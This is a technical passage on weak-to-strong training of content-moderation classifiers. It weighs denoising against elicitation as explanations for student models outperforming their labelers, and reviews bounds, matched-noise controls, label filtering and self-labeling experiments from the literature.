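Suppose the student always gives neighbors the same answer. In graph 1, a student that gets A to D right must also get X and Y right, even though both are mislabeled. In graph 2, it must get X right, but Y has no correctly labeled neighbor, so the student can learn Y's wrong label without getting anything else wrong. Y might lack such a neighbor because, perhaps, it uses slang that the others don't.

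Expansion measures how well correct labels reach the mislabeled texts. For any group of correctly labeled texts, the ratio is the share of mislabeled texts with a neighbor in the group divided by the share of correctly labeled texts in the group. The expansion, c, is the lowest ratio among all groups above a minimum size. In graph 1, A and B make up half of the correctly labeled requests and reach half of the mislabeled ones, which gives a ratio of 1. No other group has a lower ratio, so c is 1. In graph 2, all four correctly labeled requests together reach only X, so c is 0.5.

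For texts that share the same true label, the bound is

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α / (1 − 2α)] × u

- α is the labeler's error rate on these texts, which must be below one half.
- d is the share of these texts on which the student disagrees with the labeler.
- c is the expansion.
- u is the share of these texts on which the student gives some neighbor a different answer.

The bound also has two technical conditions. The minimum group size must be less than ¾(1 − 2α) of the correctly labeled texts. The share of texts on which the student disagrees with the labeler or with its own answer to a neighbor can be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

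In the movie-review experiment, the labeler was wrong on 11% of the negative reviews it labeled, and the student disagreed with it on 12%. These two figures alone leave a wide range of possibilities. If the student's disagreements covered all of the labeler's mistakes, its error would be only 1%. If it copied every mistake and added its own, its error would be 23%. The measured expansion was 0.848. With u = 0, the bound is

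0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848) ≈ 0.09

The student's error can therefore be at most 9%, which is lower than the labeler's. A tighter version of the formula lowers this bound to 5%, and the student's actual error was 4%. On positive reviews, the labeler was wrong 33% of the time and the expansion was only 0.497. The tighter bound was 37%, so it did not guarantee an improvement, and the student's error was 35%, slightly higher than the labeler's.

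These figures make the theory look a little better than it is. The published bounds match the formula only if u is zero, but real classifiers often change their answer when someone rewords a text. If the student were inconsistent on a tenth of the negative reviews, the tighter bound would be about 7%. Lang and colleagues also estimated c with a heuristic search that may have missed the worst group, and they tested a two-word rule on a single dataset.

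The formula is compatible with both explanations of moderation classifiers because it doesn't depend on where the lines in the graph come from. It works with any definition of neighbors, including paraphrases and closeness in a model's representation. Denoising would mean that the embeddings grouped reviews by general meaning and the correct labels outvoted the wrong ones in each group. If elicitation is the explanation, pretraining had already separated praise from complaint, and the rule only showed which was which. Both accounts imply high expansion and give the same bound.

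### Correcting a consistent error

A student can correct even some systematic errors without prior knowledge of harm. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) explain how in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, which builds on Lang and colleagues' theory. They divide the patterns in a text into easy ones, which the labeler can use, and hard ones, which only the student can learn.

Suppose a labeler recognizes threats only by violent words. Some threats contain both a violent word and a veiled warning, such as "I know where your kids go to school". The labeler marks these messages unsafe because of the violent word, and the student can learn from them that veiled warnings also indicate an unsafe message. It may then flag veiled threats with no violent words, which the labeler always misses. The student has to be able to recognize veiled warnings, but it doesn't need to know beforehand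 that they are harmful.

Whether this works depends on the training data. When a veiled threat appears on its own, the labeler marks it safe, which pushes the student toward doing the same. In a synthetic test, Shin and colleagues found that with very few examples containing both the easy and the hard pattern, the student struggled to learn the hard one and could even get worse at the easy one. With many such examples, it approached the accuracy of a student trained on gold labels. In their experiments with real data, gains over the labeler also correlated with the share of texts that contained both kinds of pattern.

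### Students with no pretraining

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two-layer networks without pretraining. The bottom layer computes features of the input using fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the top layer. The student has many more of these features than the teacher. It learns only from the teacher's outputs and still outperforms the teacher.

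The explanation is that the student learns patterns that are prominent in its features faster than faint ones. If the truth is one of the prominent patterns, much of the teacher's error lies in the faint ones, so stopping training early lets the student learn the truth without most of the error. If training continues, the student learns the error as well.

In the best case, the student's error, measured as a share of the target's variance, falls to roughly the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. If a gold-trained student had almost no error, the PGR would be about 0.9, or about 0.99 with a teacher error of 0.01. So even a PGR close to 1 doesn't require a pretrained concept.

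Medvedev and colleagues also proved that such students can't do better than the square. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that the students reach this limit under some conditions and improve less, or not at all, under others. The limit doesn't apply to a student that starts from a good pretrained predictor, so in this idealized setting a gain beyond the square would be a sign of prior knowledge. This would be hard to use as a test in moderation, where nobody knows the constant factors and the scores are accuracies or F1 rather than squared errors.

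Moniri and Hassani found two other ways regularization can help a student outperform its teacher. If the teacher overfitted its training data, a student with suitable regularization can smooth out some of the resulting errors. A student can also do better if its regularization favors the features that matter for the task. Pretraining is an obvious source of that preference.

### Labels that are almost random

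*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a student that becomes almost perfectly accurate by training on labels that are barely better than chance. So elicitation is not necessarily the better explanation when a student succeeds with labels that seem too poor to teach it the task.

In their model, the labeler's verdict depends slightly on the truth and mostly on a huge number of irrelevant features, each with a tiny influence. The student has the same features and more, so it could represent the labeler's rule exactly. It also fits every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. This does little damage on new examples because the effect of fitting the errors is spread thinly over so many features. The student's accuracy is

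accuracy = ½ + (1/π) × arctan(λ)

where λ is the strength of the true signal in the student's score divided by the strength of everything else. A λ of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, a λ of 1 gives 75%, and a λ of 10 gives 97%. Under the right conditions, training on more weak labels raises λ without limit. In simulations where the labeler had trained on only 50 examples, it stayed close to chance while the student's accuracy rose with the number of weak labels.

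A labeler's error can act as noise when the training set is too small for the student to learn it, even if the student could learn it from more data. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the labeler once the weak labels far outnumber the features.

The true signal is more prominent in the student's features than in the labeler's, which Wu and Sahai interpret as a result of pretraining. But many other signals are just as prominent, so prominence alone doesn't identify the right one. In some of the cases Wu and Sahai cover, the student would do no better than chance if it trained only on the smaller set of correct labels that the labeler learned from. This result is consistent with both explanations, because pretraining made the right concept easier to find, but finding it still took a large number of weak labels.

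### Models that make different mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested how much students gain from complementary knowledge, the things that one model knows and the other doesn't, with four labelers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks. It measured how similar the models' mistakes were before the students trained on the labels. For yes-or-no answers without probabilities, the measure is

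similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each 80% accurate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their labelers (r = −0.85). Much of this came from differences in accuracy, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. The paper states that this doesn't establish causation. Elicitation and denoising both predict the pattern. A student unlike its labeler may know things the labeler doesn't, or it may just be unable to predict the labeler's mistakes, so that the mistakes cancel out.

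These were the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Labeler | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the labeler's labels | 82.5% |
| Gold-trained student | 86.3% |
| Gold-trained student and labeler combined | 89.2% |

The last row estimates the accuracy a student could reach using all the knowledge in both models. This estimate is higher than the gold-trained student's accuracy, so PGR could exceed 1. The students' PGR was 0.46, but they closed only a third of the gap between the labeler's accuracy and this estimate.

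The paper then looked at questions that the labeler got wrong and the gold-trained student got right. The student trained on the labeler's labels answered 71.9% of them correctly, which the paper says "can only be due to successful elicitation". That claim is too strong, because averaging labels over similar questions could also correct many of these mistakes, and the gold-trained student could have learned the answers from gold labels rather than known them beforehand.

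On questions that the gold-trained student got wrong and the labeler got right, the student trained on the labeler's labels was right 42.2% of the time. The paper plausibly attributes this to knowledge passed on by the labeler, but some of it may be chance, because training the same model twice can change its answers to borderline questions. A second gold-trained student would show how many of these answers change by chance. The students trained with Burns and colleagues' method of mixing in the student's own answers, so students trained in the ordinary way would probably copy more of their labelers' mistakes.

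In moderation, a small student could learn drug slang from its labeler's verdicts and still judge questions about computer processes better than the labeler does. Both explanations fit this case of complementary knowledge. The student may have learned in pretraining which requests are harmful, or it may only group questions about computers in a way that lets the labeler's mistakes cancel out.

### A sharper question

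In all of these cases, the student needs some tendency to treat certain texts as alike or certain features as important. Even the random-feature students succeed only if the true labels follow a pattern that their features make prominent. Both explanations therefore predict that pretraining helps a moderation student, so finding that it helps does little to distinguish them. They differ on whether the gain requires prior knowledge of harm as well as general language features.

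An experiment could compare two student models pretrained on the same text, except that one never saw any discussion of violence, abuse or crime. Both would learn that "kill a process" has to do with computers and that two differently worded requests can mean the same thing. Developers would then train both on the same labels. If both models outscore the labeler by the same amount, the gain did not require prior knowledge of harm. If the model that never read about harm gains much less, elicitation explains the difference. The experiment can't fully separate knowledge of language from knowledge of harm, since a model can hardly learn what the word "stalking" means without learning something about harm.

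The following observations can't decide the question, because a student could produce them either way.

| Observation | If the student has only general language features | If the student already has a harm concept |
|---|---|---|
| The student beats its labeler, even by a wide margin | Wrong labels cancel among similar texts | The labels show the student which concept to use |
| The labeler always repeats its verdicts | Errors cancel if the student can't predict them | The concept overrides the errors |
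| Larger students gain more | More features make it easier to separate truth from error | Larger models learn more about harm in pretraining |
| Only pretrained students gain | Pretraining taught them which texts are alike | Pretraining taught them what is harmful |
| The gain shrinks with longer training | The student starts to learn the labeler's errors | The errors gradually overwrite the concept |
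| The gain is larger when the two models make different mistakes | The student can't predict the labeler's errors | The student knows things that the labeler doesn't |
| The student corrects some consistent errors | Texts with both easy and hard patterns taught it the hard ones | It recognized the harm without help from the labels |

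## Testing the labels: how much error is random, and what random error does to the student

Denoising can explain a student's lead only if the labeler made errors that training could average out. A tester can use the labeler, a set of gold labels and a few extra training runs to estimate the number of such errors.

### Asking the labeler again

The simplest test removes the labeler's random errors by majority vote and measures how much the labeler improves. The tester sends each gold-labeled text to the labeler many times, using the developers' original settings, along with several rewordings that keep the meaning. The majority answer is the voted labeler's verdict.

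Suppose the labeler gets 150 of 1,000 texts wrong, an error rate of 15%. It gets 100 of those texts wrong every time. The other 50 errors are random slips among the remaining 900 texts, each of which it mislabels about one time in 18. Voting removes nearly all of the slips, which lowers the error rate to about 10%.

A student with 88% accuracy beats this labeler's 85% but not the voted labeler's 90%, so averaging out the slips could explain the student's whole lead. A student with 92% accuracy does better than the labeler would with no slips, so at least two points of its lead need another explanation.

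Overall accuracy can still be misleading, because a student at 88% might correctly label 40 of the 100 texts that the labeler consistently mislabels and make new mistakes elsewhere. Scoring the student separately on those 100 texts would reveal this. If the student only averages out the labeler's random errors, it will get nearly all 100 wrong.

The number of votes matters too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports diminishing returns from repeated votes and suggests starting with three to five. In the example, five votes would leave one or two slips. But if the 50 errors came from 125 borderline texts, each with a 40% chance of a wrong verdict, five votes would still leave about 40 errors, and removing nearly all of them would take about 100 votes. The tester should keep adding votes until the error rate stops falling.

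### Why resampling is not enough

Some labelers hardly ever change their answer to the same text. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran language models on seven safety benchmarks with three random seeds each. The rates of false alarms and missed harm typically didn't change at all between seeds, and their standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 percentage points. The models always gave their most likely answer, so changing the seed could have little effect. Developers often label training data the same way, and resampling such a labeler would suggest that it makes no random errors.

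If a labeler always misjudges the same 15 of 100 phrasings of a question, resampling corrects none of these errors. Rewording the question corrects nearly all of them, because the labeler judges most rewordings correctly. A student that learns from all 100 phrasings can do the same.

Even voting across rewordings leaves some errors that a student can average out. A labeler might wrongly approve requests for one obscure poison while correctly flagging requests for 20 others. Every rewording names the same poison, so the vote stays wrong. The student may treat all 21 poisons alike and flag the obscure one too, even if it learned nothing about that poison in pretraining. The voted labeler therefore shows only the minimum error that averaging can remove. A student that beats it has corrected more than slips, but denoising across similar texts could still be the cause.

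Rewording can also make the labeler look noisier than it is. If a rewording replaces drug slang with plain English, or drops the role-play that disguised a harmful request, the labeler may get the new version right because the text has become easier. A person should check a sample of the rewordings to confirm that neither the meaning nor the difficulty has changed.

A vote among several different models, like the one Qwen used to label its data, would measure something else. Other models may know things the labeler doesn't, so their vote could correct its systematic errors as well as its slips. They also share many mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21. By the usual formula, n votes with correlation ρ are worth

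n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which is about 3.5 here. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident mistakes by a specialized judging model and compared them with the verdicts of three language models. The language models repeated the mistakes in 218 of 252 verdicts, where independence predicts about 121. The errors that survive a vote among models are therefore not a good measure of one labeler's systematic error.

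### Random flips at the labeler's error rate

The voted labeler shows how often the labeler contradicts itself. To find out what the labeler's errors do to a student, the tester can train a second student on a matched-noise control. This is a copy of the training set with gold labels, some of which are flipped at random until their error rate matches the labeler's. Both students start from the same pretrained model and train on the same texts with the same settings.

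Suppose the labeler is 85% accurate, the student trained on its labels reaches 88%, and the gold-trained student reaches 94%. If the matched-noise student reaches 93%, the labeler's errors lowered accuracy much more than random errors would have. The original student must have learned some of the pattern in those errors. Its three-point gain over the labeler could easily come from averaging out the errors that were random, so the result fits denoising well.

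If the student trained on the labeler's labels also reaches 93%, the interpretation depends on how many of the labeler's errors voting removes. If it removes most of them, denoising predicts that the two students will do about equally well. If most errors remain, elicitation becomes more plausible, because the student has overcome errors that the labeler keeps repeating. The other possibility is that the errors follow a pattern the student can't detect.

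The matched-noise student's success alone is weak evidence. It shows only that this student, with this much data, can cope with random flips, which have no pattern to learn, and not that the labeler's errors were random. It also doesn't rule out elicitation, because a pretrained student might ignore the flips by using a concept of harm it already has.

### Matching the flips by category and direction

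The rate of random flips has to match the labeler's error rate separately for each harm category and each direction of error. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training texts encourage self-harm. The labeler misses 60 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 9,800, for a total error rate of about 1.6%. Flipping 1.6% of all the labels at random would change only about 3 of the 200 self-harm labels. The control student would then learn from 197 correctly labeled examples of self-harm, while the original student had 140, and might outperform the original for that reason alone. The control should instead flip 60 of the 200 labels and 98 of the 9,800.

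Harmless texts need categories too, since a labeler may wrongly flag many harmless questions about violence but hardly any recipes. But the categories should not be too narrow. If questions about killing computer processes form their own category and the labeler gets 90% of them wrong, the control will also mislabel 90% of them, and so will contain the systematic error it is supposed to leave out.

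In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) ran a version of this control on medical images. Their labeler, BiomedCLIP, judged whether samples of lymph-node tissue contained cancer and was wrong 27.2% of the time. They trained students on 50,000 of its labels plus 10 to 1,000 gold labels, then repeated the training with BiomedCLIP's errors replaced by random label flips at the same rate. They scored the students by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

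| Task | AUC with labeler's errors | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph-node tissue (two equally common classes) | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Type of skin lesion (eight classes) | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Findings on chest X-rays (15 labels, several possible at once) | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

On the tissue task, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored about the same as BiomedCLIP, which had an AUC of 0.84. Students trained on labels with random flips would easily have beaten a labeler of that accuracy. The random flips did not match BiomedCLIP's balance of false positives and false negatives, but this probably matters little, because unequal flip rates shift a student's threshold more than its ranking. Most of the difference between the two kinds of students must come from the pattern in BiomedCLIP's errors.

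On the chest X-rays, the labeler's errors did less harm than random flips, but the comparison was biased against random flips because most findings are rare. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain finding, flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 14 correct positives and adds about 277 false ones. BiomedCLIP only separated normal from abnormal X-rays, but this kept many of the positive labels on patients who were ill. Random flips would cause the same problem in moderation for a rare category such as self-harm.

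A tester can also create artificial errors between these extremes by making the chance of a flip depend on the text. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares artificial errors, including this kind, with the errors language models make.

### Artificial errors in weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues tested several kinds of artificial error in an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper. They used a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family to turn science questions into long lists of numbers. The labelers were linear classifiers that used only the first 10 to 1,000 numbers in each list, depending on the labeler, and their accuracy ranged from about 58% to 85%. The student was a linear classifier that used the whole list, so it could reproduce any labeler's rule exactly by ignoring the extra numbers.

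They trained the student on three kinds of labels:

- With the labelers' own labels, the student did little better than its labeler. It agreed with the labeler much more often than the labeler was right, so it had learned the labeler's errors.
- With gold labels flipped at random to the same accuracy, the student scored far above its labels.
- With a mixture, made by adding random flips to the labels of the classifier that used 300 numbers, the student scored about as well as that classifier had before the flips.

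The mixture is the clearest demonstration of denoising in these experiments. The 300-number classifier was about 80% accurate, and flipping a tenth of its labels would lower their accuracy to about 74%. The student got back to roughly 80% but no higher, because training removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The result is also a warning for elicitation, because the student learned the labeler's rule even though the full list of numbers contained enough information for a gold-trained student to do better. Having that information in its pretrained features did not keep the student from learning errors that were easy to reproduce. A fine-tuned language model might behave differently, since it can change its features during training and they don't encode a labeler's rule so neatly.

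### Six patterns at one error rate

In the next experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on six sets of labels for each of three datasets. All six sets had the same error rate. One contained a weak model's actual labels. They made the other five by flipping some of the gold labels, using different methods to choose which ones.

| Texts with wrong labels | What a student has to recognize to copy the errors |
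|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | The weak model's blind spots |
| A random selection | Nothing, because there is no pattern |
| The longest | Length |
| The shortest | Length |
| Those on which the gold-trained student was least confident | Texts it finds difficult |
| Those on which the gold-trained student was most confidently right | Texts it finds easy |

The PGR varied widely between these sets, although the labels were equally accurate. Random flips produced strong students, which often kept improving throughout training. Students trained on labels with the weak model's errors often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. When the errors fell on the longest texts, the student copied them quickly.

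A labeler's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how good its student can become. A moderation labeler that is 90% accurate but flags most long messages could produce a worse student than one that is 85% accurate and makes random mistakes.

If a moderation student's accuracy rises and then falls during training while the matched-noise student's keeps rising, the moderation student is probably learning a pattern in the labeler's errors. The drop suggests that denoising can improve on those labels only to a point, but it doesn't show what produced the early gain.

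### Telling the student what the labeler thinks

Burns and colleagues also added a sentence to every question, in both training and testing, that stated the labeler's opinion. The student could then match its training labels perfectly just by repeating that opinion.

The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students gained almost nothing. With the method that mixes the student's own answers into the training target, the average fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although several tasks still showed real gains.

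The labels, their errors and the student's knowledge from pretraining were the same as before. Only the difficulty of predicting the errors had changed. Denoising explains this directly, since predictable errors don't cancel out. Elicitation can also explain it, but only if labels bring out a concept when using that concept is the easiest way to fit them, because here it was easier to repeat the stated opinion.

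Moderation data can contain hints of this kind by accident. For example, developers might collect texts from a platform that adds a warning to posts its old filter flagged. If the labeler relies on that warning, the student can copy the labeler by reading it too. Developers should remove such hints before training.

### Agreement where the labeler is wrong

A student's accuracy doesn't show how many of the labeler's mistakes the student copied, so the tester splits the gold-labeled test texts into those the labeler got right and those it got wrong, then counts how often the student agrees with the labeler in each group.

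| | Same answer as labeler | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeler right (850 texts)** | 810 | 40 |
| **Labeler wrong (150 texts)** | 80 | 70 |

This student is right on 810 + 70 = 880 texts, or 88%. It agrees with the labeler on 890, or 89%. The labeler is right on 85%, so a student that always gave the correct answer would agree with it only 85% of the time.

Only some of the 80 shared mistakes were copied from the labels. Some texts are hard for any model, and the student might have misjudged them whatever labels it trained on. The gold-trained student provides a baseline. If it makes 50 of the same mistakes, about 30 of the 80 probably came from the labels.

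This comparison needs gold labels. Li and Cai prove that, in their setting, you can't always tell from unlabeled data, even an unlimited amount, whether a student improved on its labeler. They construct two cases where each model makes the same predictions in both, but the student does better than its labeler in one and worse in the other.

The student models in Burns et al. also agreed with the labeler more often than the labeler was right. Mixing in the student's own answers reduced this agreement, mainly on texts the labeler got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the gold labels more often than with the labels it was trained on.

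The researchers also tracked the students' accuracy during training. When the student was much larger than its labeler, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training texts. The student had not yet seen any text twice, so it must have been learning patterns in the labeler's errors that carried over to new texts, not memorizing individual wrong labels. Stopping when accuracy peaked, a point the researchers could identify only with gold labels, would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on chatbot preferences and 15 on the language tasks.

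Larger students tend to copy fewer mistakes, which fits elicitation because they have better concepts from pretraining. Denoising can also explain this if a larger model groups texts in a way that makes a small model's mistakes look scattered. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for pretrained models to fit with limited fine-tuning data.

Similarity between the models may also contribute to the trend. The smallest students were close to their labelers in size and came from the same family, so they may have made many of the same mistakes on their own. Comparing each student with one of the same size trained on gold labels would show how much of the trend is due to copying.

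For a moderation classifier, the most informative texts are those the labeler still gets wrong after voting. If the student corrects many more of them than a vote among the labels of similar training texts would, denoising becomes a less likely explanation.

### Removing unstable labels

Another approach is to change the training labels and see whether the student changes. If the student averages out random errors, removing them before training should make little difference.

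Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, tried this on 14 social science tasks, such as finding mentions of immigration in political speeches. GPT-4 labeled each text three times at a temperature of 0.7. About 85% of the texts got the same label all three times, and those labels were considerably more accurate than the others. Pangakis and Wolken trained one set of students, based on the small language model BERT, on 1,250 texts per task, and another set on only the texts with consistent labels, slightly more than 1,000 per task.

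Removing the inconsistent labels lowered the average F1 by less than half a point. Of the 14 tasks, five improved, seven got worse and two stayed the same. The largest drop, 6.6 points, was on one of the two tasks closest to moderation, which are about fear speech and hate speech.

GPT-4's median accuracy was 88%, so removing the inconsistent labels probably reduced the label error from about 12% to between 9% and 10%. The students hardly benefited, which is what denoising predicts if training had already canceled those errors. But a few unstable labels would also have had little effect on a student that relied on its own concept. The smaller training set may also have hidden a small benefit, so a fairer test would remove the same number of texts at random from the other training set.

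There was also little student advantage to explain. In the main experiment, with 1,000 GPT-4 labels per task, BERT's median F1 was 0.586 and GPT-4's was 0.592. The students inherited GPT-4's habit of applying a category too freely:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 |

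Pangakis and Wolken found that many of GPT-4's early mistakes followed a pattern. In the immigration task, for example, it marked any speech that mentioned a foreign country. They improved the prompt to correct this, but the students' low precision suggests that similar errors remained.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, similarly found that removing uncertain labels and combining several models only partly repaired the damage from non-random errors. Their students also varied more between training runs than students trained on gold labels, which is another reason to train each student several times.

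### When filtering helps

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues found that removing unstable labels made a much larger difference. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each math problem ten times and kept only problems on which it often repeated the same answer. They then trained Llama 3 70B on those answers. On grade-school problems, the student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%, and its PGR from 0.07 to 0.99.

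Here, ordinary training failed to average out the unstable errors. The student had to learn to write whole solutions, and a flawed solution has less in common with neighboring examples than a wrong "safe" label does. Moderation is more like Pangakis and Wolken's tasks than like this one.

Filtering too strictly made the students worse, even though the remaining labels were more accurate. On a harder set of math problems, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. A moderation team that kept only consistent labels would similarly lose many borderline texts, and a student needs those texts to learn where the boundary is.

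Burns and colleagues had less success with filtering. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the labeler was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. They also added random errors to the weak labels to try to make the labeler harder to copy. The students copied it less, especially early in training, but their final scores didn't improve.

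### Training again on the student's labels

If a student's labels are better than its labeler's, a fresh copy of the student trained on them might do even better. EleutherAI tested this with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the labeler and Llama 3 8B as the student. The first student beat its labeler on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI then had it relabel its training set, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process once. Neither round produced a consistent gain.

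If denoising is the explanation, a second round should help when the first left many random errors. The result therefore suggests that few remained, or that the student had already learned the labeler's other errors and passed them on. EleutherAI favors an explanation closer to elicitation, in which ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The first students had also trained partly toward their own answers, which may have already given them some of the benefit of a second round.

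Another EleutherAI experiment comes close to testing averaging by itself. For each text, the researchers found the 50 training texts with the most similar activations in the pretrained student and combined their weak labels into a prediction, with no fine-tuning. This mostly did worse than the fine-tuned student, as did a linear probe fitted to the weak labels. Using these predictions to remove the 10% most doubtful labels, or to replace all the labels, also mostly did worse than ordinary training.

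This is mild evidence against the simplest version of denoising, in which the student only averages the labels of texts that its pretrained activations place close together. But those activations may group texts by topic or style instead of by the answer to the question. Fine-tuning can change the grouping so that averaging the labels removes more of the error.

### Keeping the labels most likely to be right

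The most successful filtering method here uses a separate network to predict which labels are correct. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained such a network on the labeler's internal activations, using examples with gold labels. It then trained students on only the labels that the network scored as most reliable.

On chess puzzles, the labeler was Qwen3-0.6B, which found the best move 6.9% of the time. About 95% of the labels the filter selected were correct. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that two of the students solved after training on equal numbers of examples.

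| Training examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered puzzles, labeler's moves | 27.0 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered puzzles as easy as the filtered ones, labeler's moves | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered puzzles, labeler's moves | 35.4 | 44.1 |
| Filtered puzzles, gold moves | 35.3 | 43.6 |
| Unfiltered puzzles, gold moves | 36.3 | 39.9 |

Filtering helped both students. The filter favored easy puzzles, but the second row shows that easier puzzles alone explain only part of the smaller student's gain and none of the larger one's. Replacing the remaining wrong moves with the official answers didn't help. According to a chess program, many of those supposedly wrong moves were at least as good as the official answers.

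The choice of puzzles also mattered, apart from label accuracy. When trained on gold moves, the larger student solved 43.6% of the test puzzles with the filtered training set and 39.9% with the unfiltered one. An improvement after filtering therefore doesn't show that wrong labels had lowered the student's accuracy.

In the first row, the larger student trained on moves from a very poor labeler, yet came within two points of the same model trained on gold moves. That looks like elicitation, where the labels show the student what kind of answer to give and the student uses its own knowledge of chess to choose good moves. Averaging may also have contributed, because a poor player's wrong moves are spread over many possibilities. Safe/unsafe labels that were wrong this often would teach the student the wrong answer.

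Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of students, each on the previous student's labels. Without filtering, the largest student's score rose only from 38.1% to 39.1%. With filtering at each step, it rose from 44.1% to 48.2%. The small gain without filtering fits EleutherAI's finding that relabeling alone adds little.

A moderation team can use this study's controls. After filtering its labels, it should train one student on the filtered texts with gold labels and another on a random sample of the same size with the labeler's labels. Because the filter itself learned from gold labels, some of the filtered student's advantage over the labeler may come from those human judgments rather than from denoising or elicitation.

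## Testing the student: what it knew about harm before training

Elicitation depends on what the student had already learned, so a tester can look for a concept of harm in the student just before it is trained on the labeler's verdicts. A stronger test is to change the pretraining text, the number of labels or the rule behind the labels, and check whether the student's gain over its labeler also changes.

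### Asking the untrained student

The quickest test is to ask the student, before training, to classify the gold-labeled texts using the labeling policy. If it already outscores its labeler, training on the labels can make it worse. This happened in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, where the models had seen chess games in pretraining. Some strong students trained on a very weak labeler's moves solved fewer puzzles than models of the same size without that training.

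The tester should take the texts that the labeler gets wrong even after voting and score the untrained student separately on the labeler's false alarms and misses. Separate scores are needed because a student that calls everything safe would get every false alarm right. A student that ignores the content and answers "safe" 70% of the time would get about 70% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses right. These two percentages add up to 100% for any student that ignores the content, so only a sum well above 100% suggests that the student has knowledge that is missing from the labeler's verdicts.

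A poor score is weak evidence that the student lacked knowledge of harm, because a model that has only learned to continue text may not respond sensibly to a question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, prompted pretrained Llama 3 models on three benchmarks and found that they often did no better than guessing. On one of these, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model recognizes common misconceptions, the same model reached 91% after training on labels it produced itself. Small students such as DistilBERT are even harder to question, because their pretraining only taught them to fill in missing words.

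A good score can also mislead if the student is a chat model, as the HarmBench student was. Wen, Ankner and colleagues mention that Llama 2's chat models learned from nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgments. Such a student may have learned its concept of harm from people's safety judgments rather than from pretraining. Testing the base model the same way would help distinguish between these two sources.

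### Letting the student label the data itself

Prompting may fail only because the prompt doesn't convey the task to the student. Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed Internal Coherence Maximization, which gets around this without outside labels. It searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. Suppose someone labels requests for poison and requests for stalking help "unsafe" and recipes "safe". A model with a concept of harm can predict the label of a bomb-making request from those examples. If the labels followed no concept the model had learned, the examples wouldn't help.

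The method gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × Σ log P(each label, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "reply A is better than B" and "reply B is better than A". The constant α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, lets the model predict its label from the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. The starting labels matter little. In one test all of them were wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately.

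The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The Alpaca task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, so it comes closest to moderation.

| Source of the training labels | Math solutions | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| One human annotator per item | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
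| The student itself | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o was the labeler, and voting should have removed most of its random errors. The students still did better with their own labels, by nine points on TruthfulQA and under three on Alpaca. This is good evidence that the larger student had knowledge that GPT-4o's labels didn't bring out. Some of that knowledge could be memorized answers, since TruthfulQA is a popular benchmark, but nobody outside Meta can search Llama's pretraining text to check.

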